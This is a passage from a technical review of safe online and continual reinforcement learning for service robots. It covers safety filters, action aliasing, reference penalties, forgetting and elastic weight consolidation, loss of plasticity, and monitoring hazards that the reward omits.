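In another test in the same paper, every run that kept imitating ended with a success rate of zero, so the drop in performance is more certain than its size. Making the imitation term ten times weaker or stronger didn't prevent the collapse. The policy's actions became less varied, so the critic had a narrow set of experiences to learn from and got worse at distinguishing good states from bad ones.

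Islam and colleagues recommend freezing the imitation network when online learning begins but continuing to use it. In one of their algorithms, the frozen network outputs several actions and the critic, which keeps learning, selects the best. This worked only when the frozen network could represent distinct alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. With a simpler network that could represent only one option and small variations on it, performance collapsed even after imitation stopped.

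*AllDayNav* provides contrary evidence. Its learner also imitates actions from the robot's own trips, and this raised average success from 87.0% to 97.2% in five simulated scenes. This probably worked partly because the learner copies only successful trips, which excludes many of the mistakes. A team that keeps imitating after discarding its old data should at least copy only successful trips.

### Penalising distance from a frozen reference

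A related remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, π_ref, and penalise the actor for moving away from it:

L(actor) = −average of Q(s, π(s)) + λ · average of ‖π(s) − π_ref(s)‖²

The designer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy passes a shelf at 0.5 metres per second, and the critic wrongly predicts 2 extra points for each additional metre per second. The loss is lowest at a speed of 0.5 + 1/λ, so the actor settles at 0.7 metres per second with λ = 5 and at 1.5 with λ = 1. The penalty reduces the effect of the critic's error but sets no top speed, so the control logic still has to enforce one. The penalty also limits correct changes. On the mopped floor, it would pull the robot back towards the straight route.

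*NavCMPO* applies this penalty to planned paths, alongside a learning method that limits the size of each update. The limit is relative to the policy version that collected the latest data, so many small changes can still add up to a large one. The penalty's reference policy stays fixed throughout. In 100 simulated indoor scenes, average success was 73.5% both with and without the penalty, but the penalty raised path efficiency, a score that combines success with route length, from 56.8 to 64.2.

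Sheng and colleagues left the penalty out and relied on limited updates and frozen layers. They say removing it improved performance, but their published comparisons don't include a run with the penalty. The evidence that it makes navigation more successful is therefore weak, although it may stop a robot from taking needlessly long routes.

### Which policies learned on real robots

The table gives each policy's performance on a physical robot, but a policy tested this way may have been trained entirely in a simulator.

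| Work | Where the policy learned | Result on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hirose and colleagues | On the real robot | 0.27 human takeovers per lap, compared with 0.73 for the next-best method |
| *AllDayNav* | On the real robot, and separately in a simulator | Success rose from 58% to 96% in a laboratory, 60% to 97% in a living room, and 49% to 87% in a home |
| Sheng and colleagues | In a simulator | 14 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 before fine-tuning |
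| *NavCMPO* | In a simulator | 20 of 30 trials, compared with 16 of 30 before fine-tuning |
| He and colleagues | In a simulator | Success rose from 32% to 51% on a wheeled robot, and from 34% to 55% on a four-legged one |

Hirose and colleagues tested each policy for five laps in each of three locations. With their method, the robot hit pedestrians three times and small objects 21 times in those 15 laps. The next-best method, which kept training on J without the new rewards, hit pedestrians 12 times and objects 40 times. Learning from rewards helped, but three collisions with people in 15 laps would be unacceptable in service. Avoiding people was a learned preference, so enforcing it required separate control logic.

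The robot in *AllDayNav* sets its own tasks. A vision-language model describes the places the robot has seen, writes instructions such as "find the coffee machine", and selects a matching picture as the goal. The success rates in the table come from 100 instructions per location that the robot never used in training. By the end, its trips were also about half as long as at the start.

However, the image comparison that provides the reward also decides whether a trip succeeded, so the robot's score rises even if it learns to stop somewhere that merely looks like the goal. None of the main measures (success, path efficiency and trip length) counts collisions, so a robot that bumped into furniture on every trip could still score 100%. The robot carries a laser scanner for avoiding obstacles, but the paper acknowledges that its exploration has no explicit constraints for safety-critical settings.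 The results show that a policy can improve substantially on a real robot, but not whether it did so safely.

Sheng and colleagues avoided the problem of a bad critic by training without one. For each camera view, their policy proposes 16 paths, and software scores them on a small map made from the current depth image. The update makes paths that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Each round took about two hours of data collection and one hour of training on a single graphics processor, so the eight rounds took about a day.

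In the simulated homes used for training, the success rate rose from 0.601 to 0.687, and the policy also improved in homes it hadn't seen, as described above. A competing method with a critic reached only 0.527 in the unseen homes. The trials on a real four-legged robot are much weaker evidence, because a gap of four or more successes in favour of fine-tuning would occur by chance about 17% of the time even if fine-tuning had made no difference.

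### The case for learning in a simulator

Retraining in simulation lets a policy learn from collisions without hurting anyone and, like any periodic retraining, leaves time to test the result. *NavCMPO* adapts its policy in simulation because unrestricted learning on physical robots would create safety risks. Deployment data can still inform the simulation, as when Dai and colleagues fitted simulated dynamics to their robot's recorded motion.

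The method can only correct problems that the simulator reproduces. Hirose and colleagues chose to learn on the real robot partly because models of pedestrians are often wrong. Their building had glass walls and chairs with thin legs, which sensors can easily miss. If the simulator's depth camera detects every pane of glass, the policy won't learn to be careful around glass. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, the robot could learn to drive straight at people.

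Sheng and colleagues' scoring method might offer a compromise. It needs only a depth image and a goal, and a deployed robot can record both. A learner could score new paths against the day's images overnight, without the robot driving any of them. This might teach the robot to keep clear of furniture, but one image can't show how a person will react to the robot's approach.

For most robots that work around the public, learning between shifts seems the better default. At three hours a round, two or three rounds fit overnight, with time to test the result before morning. Live learning makes more sense when conditions change within hours, or when the problem is how people respond to the robot, which simulators and old recordings can't reliably show.

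## Learning when the executed action differs from the proposed one

An actor-critic learner needs one action for each record, but when the safety filter corrects a step, that step has two. Suppose the delivery robot is 1.3 metres from an obstacle, where the barrier filter described earlier caps its speed at 0.8 metres per second. The policy proposes 1.2 metres per second, but the robot executes 0.8 and moves 4 centimetres in the next 50 milliseconds. The learning program has to credit the reward for that movement to one of the two commands.

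### Three ways to store a corrected step

The simplest choice is to store the proposed action, which treats the filter as part of the robot's environment. In this state, proposals of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 all move the robot 4 centimetres and earn the same reward, so the critic learns to value them the same as 0.8. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. They prove that a perfectly accurate critic gives the same value to all commands that the filter turns into the same executed action. The actor improves by following the slope of the critic's estimates, so where those estimates are flat it gets no signal to propose a lower speed.

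If the program stores the executed action instead, the critic learns the true value of 0.8 but never gets data on 1.2. Suppose it has learned values of 5.0 for 0.4 metres per second and 5.4 for 0.8. It may extrapolate to 5.8 for 1.2, and the actor will then ask for even higher speeds. To prevent this, the learner has to run the actor's choice through the filter before the critic evaluates it. The critic's target becomes

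y = r + γ · Q′(s′, Φ(s′, π(s′)))

where Φ(s, a) is the action the robot executes when the policy proposes a in state s. The actor's loss needs the same change. The critic now evaluates only permitted commands, but the actor still gets no guidance on its speed. If it changes its proposal from 1.2 to 1.1, the filter's output stays at 0.8, so the slope is again zero.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the learner treats the filter as part of the environment or computes gradients through it. For some algorithms with randomised policies, even the individual updates are identical. In their experiments, action aliasing did more harm when the learner computed gradients through the filter.

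The remedy is to store both actions and subtract a penalty for the difference:

r(penalised) = r − w · ‖a(proposed) − a(executed)‖²

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.01 for proposing 0.9, 0.16 for 1.2 and 0.49 for 1.5. When the critic learns from proposed actions and penalised rewards, its estimates fall as the proposal rises above the cap of 0.8, which gives the actor a gradient back towards the cap.

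| Stored for this step | What the critic learns about 1.2 | If engineers later change the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | It is as good as 0.8 | The record may no longer be true |
| Executed action | Nothing directly | The record stays true |
| Both, with a penalty | It is slightly worse than 0.8 | The learner can recalculate the correction |

The last column matters for a robot that stays in service for months. Suppose engineers lower the filter's rate constant κ from 1 to 0.4 per second because the floor is often wet. The speed cap at 1.3 metres falls from 0.8 to 0.32 metres per second, so proposing 1.2 metres per second now moves the robot 1.6 centimetres instead of 4. Old records that pair the executed speed of 0.8 with 4 centimetres are still correct, provided the robot itself responds as before, but those that pair the proposed speed of 1.2 with 4 centimetres are wrong under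 the new filter.

There is fairly good evidence that penalizing corrections helps training. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared ways of correcting unsafe actions in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor (a four-propeller drone). Training improved when they subtracted a penalty from the reward at every correction. Markgraf and colleagues also cite experiments on real quadrotors in which penalties proportional to the size of the correction often worked better than a constant penalty or none.

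If the weight w is too large, the robot might learn to avoid the corridor. With w = 100, it loses 16 points for a single correction from 1.2 to 0.8, more than the 10 points it gains for reaching the door. A policy that proposes only permitted commands incurs no penalty, so in principle the best safe policy remains the best. But a policy that explores by randomly varying its commands is penalized whenever the variation crosses the cap, so it will learn to keep its commands somewhat below the cap.

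### The theorem that filtering need not cost performance

Many researchers have assumed that a safety filter limits how good a policy can become. Oh and colleagues prove that this isn't necessarily so. They treat the filter as part of the environment, as in the first storage method, and call the result a *filtered* Markov decision process. Their theorem makes three claims:

1. **Safety.** The robot stays in the safe set throughout learning, whatever the policy proposes.
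2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that provably converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges in the filtered one.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The robot is provably safe because it starts in the safe set and the filter only outputs actions that keep it there. The learning algorithm's convergence guarantee still holds because the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed rules.

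The optimality proof compares the actions available in the two problems. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The set of actions that can come out of the filter is therefore exactly the set of safe actions. If V(s) is the highest expected return from state s, then

max over all proposals a of { r(s, Φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)] } = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] }

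where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The left side defines the best return in the filtered environment, and the right side defines the best return for a policy that must choose safe actions itself. Because γ is below 1, only one set of values V can satisfy such an equation, so the two best returns are equal.

Action aliasing is consistent with this result. When the best safe speed is 0.8, proposing 1.2 or 1.5 is optimal in the filtered environment because the robot still executes 0.8. The theorem doesn't cover what such a policy would do without the filter.

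### How the assumptions fare on a changing robot

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. The barrier filter in the example is stricter. By the earlier stopping-distance limit, a robot 1.3 metres from a stationary obstacle could safely travel at 1.6 metres per second on a dry floor, but the filter caps it at 0.8. For this filter, the same proof shows only that learning can reach the best performance the filter permits. To get the full benefit, engineers have to make the filter less restrictive, which reduces the margin they may need for sensor errors.

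The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in the safe set and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter never change. These assumptions suit online fine-tuning poorly, because teams usually want to fine-tune when the dynamics have changed. A robot that drives onto a newly mopped floor may already be outside the safe set, and a filter calibrated for dry-floor braking won't detect this.

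A lasting change, such as a new floor covering, is easier to handle. Oh and colleagues note that one filter can serve any number of policies as long as the dynamics and the failure states stay the same. If either changes, engineers can compute a new filter and start again from a safe state, and the theorem then applies to the new conditions. If the floor is wet only on some days and the robot can sense it, wetness can be part of the state, so the same dynamics cover both wet and dry days. Neither approach covers a gradual change that nobody has measured, such as tyre wear.

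The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning will take, since it describes only what happens as learning approaches its end point. Many algorithms that train large neural networks have no convergence proof to carry over.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small car drove to a goal among four pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it circled as fast as it could without crossing the wall. They trained each method five times. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. The car had no violations in either task with this filter. Another filter used a neural network's estimate of the safety margin. The car had some violations with it, but fewer than with either of two standard methods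 that had no filter.

The filtered policies matched or beat the unfiltered ones on both tasks, and with the simulation-based filter they also learned faster on the circling task. This supports the theorem, but under two favourable conditions that a real robot's filter lacks. The walls and pillars never moved, and the filter's predictions appear to have come from the same simulator that the car drove in, so its model was essentially exact.

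### Policies that depend on the filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured what happens without the filter. They trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with and without a barrier filter and with and without a penalty for unsafe proposals. They then tested each policy on 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
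|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than the one trained without any protection. The filtered policy had learned that driving at obstacles had no bad consequences, whereas the unprotected policy had experienced collisions during training.

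The penalty accounts for nearly all the improvement with the filter off. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be due to chance in 1,000 tests. The gap widened when the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion (91.7% against 87.6%), so the filter may also help policies cope with uncertainty. The filter's clearest benefit was preventing collisions during training, which is essential on a real robot.

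The penalty was also large. It is the sum of the amount by which a proposal breaks the barrier condition and a term that grows with the size of the correction. With the paper's settings, the proposal of 1.2 against a cap of 0.8 incurs a penalty of about 87 points, more than the robot can earn by driving straight at the goal at full speed for four steps.

Yang and colleagues want policies that need no filter at run time, partly because walking robots have limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own position. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation by the combined method and ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when commanded to move straight at them, and it climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps. But a policy that fails in 7% of simulated trips isn't ready to work around people without a filter. If the robot keeps learning, removing the filter would also make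 safety depend on weights that change. Making the policy less dependent on the filter is still useful, because it adds a second layer of protection if the filter fails.

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, examined the opposite situation, in which engineers add a filter to a finished policy. A simulated drone learned to fly through narrow mazes by imitating an expert controller rather than from rewards. They trained one set of policies with the safety layer and another without it. The table gives the number of flights out of 108 that reached the goal.

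| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer added | Trained without layer, no layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

Policies trained with the layer always did worse when the team switched it off, although most of the failed flights ran out of time and only six hit a wall. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it cut arrivals from 90 to 60 with the smallest dataset, but did not reduce them with the two larger ones. Each count covers only three trained policies, each flown through six mazes from six starting points. A gap of six flights could therefore come from one policy failing on one maze, and the results for the two larger datasets don't show that either approach is better.

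A safety layer added after training can trap a robot. In one failure, the layer reduced the drone's acceleration to zero at a bend, and the drone came to rest. Its laser scan then stayed the same, so the policy kept proposing the same acceleration and the layer kept cancelling it. The policy trained with the layer proposed a similar forward acceleration but a different sideways one. Because the layer limits the two together, this proposal kept enough forward acceleration for the drone to get through the bend.

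Findeisen and colleagues also updated partly trained policies during flight. About two thirds of the proposed accelerations broke the limit, but the filter kept every executed one within it. Without the filter, drones hit walls in nearly all flights. The experiment is direct evidence that a filter can enforce a limit while the policy's weights change, but it does not show useful learning, because the updates did not make the drones reach the goal more often.

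### CAPSULE: learning the correction itself

A policy can also get help from a second network that learns to anticipate the filter. In *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the executed action has three parts:

a(executed) = a(policy) + a(compensator) + a(barrier)

The compensator is a network trained on past corrections, and the barrier filter makes any further change needed for safety. In the corridor, the policy proposes 1.2, the untrained compensator adds nothing, and the filter subtracts 0.4. The program stores −0.4 as the compensator's training target. Later, the compensator might subtract 0.35, leaving the filter to subtract 0.05. The compensator's errors don't endanger anyone, because the filter checks the sum of the policy's proposal and the compensator's correction.

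CAPSULE keeps one buffer of total corrections for the compensator and another of executed actions for the policy. The policy's learning algorithm assumes that the policy chose the stored actions. It didn't choose an executed speed of 0.8, so the update is only approximate.

Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated walking and running machines with speed limits. It still broke the limits, but less often than three methods based on soft constraints. Its filter relies on a dynamics model learned from a million recorded steps, and when no command satisfies the barrier condition, the filter relaxes the condition with a penalty. The limit is therefore not strictly a hard constraint. Keeping to a speed limit in open space is also a simpler problem than avoiding moving obstacles.

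### AutoSafe: blending before the limit

The AutoSafe system, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replaces the sudden switch to a backup controller with a gradual one:

a(executed) = (1 − λ) · a(policy) + λ · a(safe)

Here a(safe) comes from a fixed controller. The weight λ depends on a safety margin Δ, which is 1 well inside the limits and 0 at the boundary:

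λ = (exp(p·(1 − Δ)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The sharpness p, which the system learns along with the policy, determines how late the blending begins. Suppose the policy proposes 1.2 metres per second, the safe controller proposes 0, and half the margin remains. With p = 1, λ is 0.38 and the robot moves at 0.75 metres per second. With p = 5, λ is 0.08 and it moves at 1.11 metres per second. At the boundary, λ is 1 regardless of what the system has learned, so the safe controller has full control there.

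Blending preserves some gradient for training the actor. If the policy lowers its proposed speed by 0.1, the executed speed falls by 0.1 × (1 − λ), whereas under a hard switch it doesn't change. Blending also scales random exploration by 1 − λ, so the robot explores less as it gets closer to the limit. As with CogRun, described earlier, blending can dangerously average two incompatible manoeuvres if the policy would pass an obstacle on one side and the safe controller on the other.

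The benefit is clearest when the task conflicts with the safe controller. Cao, Zhao and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole. The safe controller steered the cart to the centre of the track, but the task was to hold it 10 or 20 centimetres to one side. With a hard switch, the intervention rate fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's loss rose sharply. With blending, the average λ kept falling.

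Across four simulated tasks, AutoSafe had no violations in its main results. On the quadrotor, it scored 741 points against 18 for a hard switch. On a four-legged robot, it scored 2,015 against 1,881, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. On both tasks, the safe controller was set to take full control before the robot reached the edge of its recoverable region. When it took full control only at the edge, AutoSafe averaged one violation per run on each task. AutoSafe also beat a barrier filter, but that filter's margin appears to ignore speed, so it couldn't correct force commands properly.

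The team then ran AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole. A Raspberry Pi on the machine chose actions 50 times a second, and a remote workstation periodically sent it new weights. In all three runs, the system operated safely while its performance improved and λ fell. The method can therefore run on inexpensive hardware with live updates. However, engineers understand a cart on a track far better than a robot moving among pedestrians.

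### What to log, and how to read a falling intervention rate

For every step, the robot should log:

- the observation and the remaining safety margin
- the proposed action and the executed action
- the reward before any penalty, and the penalty separately
- which rule intervened, if any
- the versions of the policy and the filter, including settings such as κ and the clearance

The learner can build any of the three kinds of record from these fields, and engineers can change the penalty or the filter without discarding months of data. A system with a compensator or a blend should log each contribution separately. In CAPSULE, for example, the filter's own corrections can shrink while the policy still proposes 1.2, and in AutoSafe, λ can fall in an unchanged situation just because p has risen.

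A falling intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean the policy has improved, even when the filter stays the same. Suppose a policy needs correction in 10% of steps near people and 1% of steps elsewhere. In a busy week, when half the steps are near people, the overall rate is 5.5%. In a quiet week, when a fifth are, it falls to 2.8%, although the policy hasn't changed. The rate also falls if an update leads the robot to avoid busy corridors or stand still more often, so engineers should read it alongside the number of completed trips.

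The size of the corrections matters as well as their frequency. In Findeisen and colleagues' drone study, the layer corrected about two fifths of proposals even after training on the full dataset. But when they measured the size of such corrections for one policy, the typical corrected proposal was only about 2% beyond the limit. A robot that needs fewer but larger corrections could be more dangerous if its filter failed.

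The best way to check whether a new policy proposes safer actions is to replay a fixed set of logged observations, including plenty from crowded places, through both the old and new policies. Engineers then pass both sets of proposals through the same version of the filter and compare how many it corrects and by how much. If the new policy needs fewer and smaller corrections, its proposals have become safer in those situations. A drop in the daily correction rate without an improvement in this test probably means the robot encountered easier conditions.

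## How continual learning goes wrong in a physical system

A policy that has improved for weeks can still become dangerous. Training can erase behaviour it learned earlier, or leave the network unable to learn anything new. The policy's choices can prevent it from collecting the data that would correct a mistake, and its reward can rise while a hazard grows. The robot and its surroundings also change, which can make the control logic wrong. Unlike the early fall in performance described above, these failures usually don't go away with more training of the same kind.

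### Forgetting safe behaviour

A network uses the same weights in many situations, so training in one situation changes its behaviour in others. Suppose a simple policy sets the delivery robot's speed to b − c·n, where n is 1 when a person is near and 0 otherwise. With b = 1.2 and c = 0.7, the robot travels at 1.2 metres per second in an empty corridor and at 0.5 near people. It then works nights for two weeks, and none of its new records involve a person. Training on these records raises b to 1.5, because that speed earns more reward at night, and leaves c unchanged, because c has no effect when nobody is near. The robot now passes people at 0.8 metres per second instead of 0.5.

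Old records prevent this only while they remain in the replay buffer. A buffer the size of the forest robot's holds about 14 hours of driving, so two eight-hour night shifts would replace all the daytime experience. The first visible sign may be a run of hard interventions on the next busy morning. Engineers can find the problem earlier by replaying logged observations from every condition the robot has worked in, as they would to compare two versions of a policy.

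*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) is a common way to reduce forgetting. It makes the weights that mattered most in earlier conditions harder to change:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · sum of Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the ordinary training loss in the new condition, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢ* is its value when the previous condition ended. Fᵢ estimates the weight's importance. To calculate Fᵢ, the learner takes actions recorded in the old condition, measures how strongly each action's log-probability responds to a small change in the weight, and averages the squares. The designer chooses λ, the overall strength.

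In the corridor example, suppose L_new is (b − 1.5)², with λ = 10 and an importance of 0.4 for b. The loss is then lowest at b = 1.3, so the robot passes people at 0.6 metres per second instead of 0.8 and travels at only 1.3 metres per second in empty corridors. Raising b to 1.5 and c to 1.0 would give the best speed in both situations, but EWC penalises each weight separately, so it discourages the change to b even when a change to c compensates for it.

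### Damaged robots with a speed limit

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) measured forgetting on two simulated running robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". After every million training steps, the simulator removed the robot's back or front legs or repaired it. Each robot earned reward for running forwards and incurred a cost when it exceeded a speed limit that stayed the same throughout.

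They compared three methods, running each five times. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) maximizes reward while keeping the average cost within a budget. The second method combines EWC with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update, and ignores the cost. Their own method, Safe EWC, also combines PPO with EWC but subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

Each cell below gives results for the intact robot, the robot without back legs, and the robot without front legs, in that order. "Reward lost" is the percentage drop in reward from the end of one period in a condition to the start of the next period in the same condition, so a negative number means the robot did better when the condition returned.

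| Robot and measure | CPO | PPO with EWC | Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, cost | 787 / 386 / 630 | 25,044 / 1,074 / 707 | 680 / 396 / 17 |
| Cheetah, reward lost (%) | 47 / 68 / 108 | 26 / 72 / 31 | 20 / 62 / 36 |
| Cheetah, final reward | 2,034 / 1,612 / 1,123 | 4,690 / 1,707 / 1,386 | 2,693 / 1,634 / 1,144 |
| Ant, cost | 874 / 914 / 872 | 11,543 / 2,551 / 6,847 | 323 / 218 / 305 |
| Ant, reward lost (%) | 15 / 51 / 44 | −402 / −7 / 21 | −507 / −17 / 32 |
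| Ant, final reward | 2,901 / 2,635 / 2,590 | 3,973 / 2,407 / 3,103 | 2,881 / 2,319 / 2,739 |

Safe EWC forgot less than CPO in all six conditions and had a lower cost in five. The large negative figures for the ant are mostly due to slow learning. With the two EWC methods, the ant was still learning to walk and kept improving from one visit to the next.

The comparison can't show that EWC caused the difference, because CPO builds on a different algorithm from PPO. A later study by Coursey and colleagues (2026) helps by including plain PPO among the eight methods it tests. It also adds a simulated robot arm that must close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. The task changed every two million steps, and the arm went through the sequence twice. The cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees, which is 90 for a mug lying on its side.

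Two of the added methods, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, adjust the penalty for cost automatically during training. Experience replay mixes old records into each update. The last addition, Cost-Fisher EWC, changes how EWC measures each weight's importance. It divides each old record's contribution by 1 plus the record's cost, so weights that produced unsafe actions can change more easily.

Each cell in this table gives reward (or success rate for the arm), forgetting, and cost. A forgetting score of 0.24 means the robot had lost about 24% of its gains in a condition by the time that condition returned.

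| Method | Cheetah | Ant | Arm with mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 0.24 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 0.02 / 9,181 | 89% / 0.44 / 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 0.59 / 496 | 2,709 / 0.30 / 886 | 85% / 0.56 / 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 / 0.28 / 831 | 2,676 / 0.00 / 1,010 | 12% / 0.03 / 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 / 0.24 / 577 | 2,689 / 0.01 / 801 | 1% / −0.62 / 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 / 0.24 / 6,423 | 3,645 / 0.01 / 11,062 | 88% / 0.37 / 130,253 |
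| Experience replay | 505 / 0.17 / 667 | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 0.18 / 393 | 2,690 / 0.05 / 312 | 14% / 0.07 / 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 / 0.22 / 6,294 | 3,740 / 0.01 / 11,209 | 79% / 0.51 / 126,259 |

On the cheetah, adding EWC to PPO left the forgetting score unchanged at 0.242. The two safe methods built on PPO also forgot far less than CPO, so CPO's forgetting probably comes largely from its basic algorithm. Neither study tested PPO with Safe EWC's cost penalty but without EWC, a comparison that would show whether EWC contributes anything to Safe EWC's results. The closest comparison is PPO-Lag, which forgot less than Safe EWC on both the ant and the arm.

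### Why neither variant solved the problem

Safe EWC kept the two running robots close to their speed limits, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks. An arm that has hardly learned a task has little to forget, which makes its forgetting score look better than it should. The ranking by cost for the arm is also uncertain, because the standard deviation was larger than the average for every method except Safe EWC.

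Safe EWC's speed limit is also only a penalty on the reward. The cheetah's reward per step is its speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. At the limit of 3.2 metres per second it gets about 3.2 points, and exceeding the limit subtracts 5. A cheetah that could run faster than 8.2 metres per second would therefore get more reward by breaking the limit at every step.

Cost-Fisher EWC did not reliably reduce violations. On the running robots, the cost of a step is 0 or 1, so an unsafe record still counts half as much as a safe one. For the arm, a record with a mug on its side counts only 1/91 as much as a safe one, yet the arm's cost was about the same as with ordinary EWC. Leaving unsafe behaviour unprotected makes it easier to change, but training does not push the policy to change it if the reward ignores the cost.

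The team also tried adding the cost to Safe EWC's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They suggest that the penalty may have been too weak. But the results match those of PPO with EWC to every printed digit, so the penalty probably had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss doesn't change how training adjusts the weights.

Both studies used soft constraints and gave the learner a signal when the task changed. EWC needs that signal because it saves the weights and calculates their importance at each task change. A delivery robot often gets no such signal when someone waxes the floor. The task changes in the studies were also drastic. The 2025 study notes that when only mass or friction changed, a single policy could learn to handle every version. This is encouraging for a delivery robot, whose floors and loads vary in that way, but learning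 one policy for all of them still requires enough data from each.

The most useful finding for a robot in service is that CPO's safety cost jumped when the arm switched from the tap task to the button task, and again when the button task returned later, even though the rule about the mug hadn't changed. Engineers should therefore lower the robot's speed after any known change of site, load or floor, and keep it low until the policy passes a replay test for the new condition. They can also reserve part of every training batch for old records, especially those made near people, and keep the distance limit in the control logic, where forgetting can't affect it.

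### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also keep its old skills but gradually stop learning new ones, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. One cause is that some of its units stop learning. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If training pushes z below zero for every input the robot meets, the unit always outputs zero and is called dead. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the loss, so the learning algorithm leaves them as they are. A network with many dead units has fewer ways to change its behaviour.

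On the robot, this looks like slow adaptation. The policy might have learned a new floor covering in two days in the first month, but in the tenth month still need frequent interventions after two weeks. A persistently difficult floor would look the same. To tell the two apart, engineers can train a copy of the current network, away from the robot, on a fixed set of recorded examples and compare the number of updates it needs with the number the original network needed. If the copy needs many more, they can give each dead unit new random input weights and set its output weights to zero. This leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged at first but lets the unit learn again. They can also retrain an earlier network on the stored records.

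EWC can produce similar symptoms for a different reason. Every completed task adds another penalty on changing the weights, so new tasks become harder to learn. The remedy in this case is to weaken or merge the old penalties. Coursey and colleagues suggest that Cost-Fisher EWC reduces this difficulty. Their best evidence is the ant's reward, which rose from 3,645 to 3,740, but results typically varied by about 300 points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

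These experiments are also too short to reveal a slow decline. The running robots trained for eight million steps. A delivery robot that makes 20 decisions a second reaches that number in 111 hours, or about two weeks of eight-hour shifts. We can't tell from such a benchmark whether the robot's network can still learn after a year.

### Places the robot stops visiting

A policy's mistakes can also stop it from collecting the data that would correct them. In the earlier corridor example, the straight route was worth 6.2 points on a dry floor and the detour 3.1. Suppose someone mops the floor one morning, and the robot slides into the trolley on two trips in a row, scoring −18.1 points each time. If the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result, the estimate for the straight route falls from 6.2 to 3.8 and then to 1.6, so the robot switches to the detour. An hour later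 the floor is dry and the straight route is worth 6.2 again, but the robot no longer drives there, so its estimate stays at 1.6.

Four dry trips would bring the estimate back above 3.1. If the robot makes 40 trips a day and tries the corridor at random on 1% of them, it will take about ten days to make those four trips, but without random exploration it will never make them.

A more serious problem than the wasted time arises when the detour closes and the robot has to use the corridor again. By then, the replay buffer may contain no records from the corridor, and later training may have changed how the policy behaves there. Nobody has tested the policy in the corridor for weeks. Average results don't reveal this risk, because the robot can't have collisions in a place it avoids.

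A map of the number of recent visits to each area shows gaps in the recent records. It should separate the visits by condition, since a hundred trips through an empty lobby are weak evidence about a crowded one. When an area has no recent records, staff can send the robot through at low speed during a quiet period, with the control logic active and someone watching. The learner can also keep a minimum number of old records from each area, though these become misleading if the area changes.

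### A reward that rises while a hazard grows

The 2025 cheetah experiment shows what can happen when a reward leaves out a hazard. On the intact robot, PPO with EWC, whose reward ignored the speed limit, earned more than twice as much reward as CPO. An engineer who compared only rewards would have chosen it, even though its safety cost was 32 times as high.

With a delivery robot, the missing hazard may be less obvious. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per second and carries a box 30 centimetres wide, with its centre of mass 80 centimetres above the platform. In a turn of radius r, the box undergoes a sideways acceleration of v²/r. It tips when this exceeds

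9.81 × 0.15 / 0.80 = 1.84 metres per second squared

At 0.8 metres per second, a quarter-turn with a one-metre radius takes 2.0 seconds, and the sideways acceleration is 35% of the tipping limit. At 1.3 metres per second, the turn takes 1.2 seconds and the acceleration is 92% of the limit. The faster turn raises the learner's reward by about 0.75 points per corner. The robot hasn't hit anything, and a filter that checks only distances would not intervene. At 1.36 metres per second the box falls, possibly onto someone.

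To catch this kind of problem, engineers need to track measurements that the reward doesn't include, such as peak sideways acceleration, braking force and speed near people. They should check the highest values as well as averages, because one fast corner can tip a box. If a measurement gets steadily worse while the reward rises, they should stop the updates and find out why.

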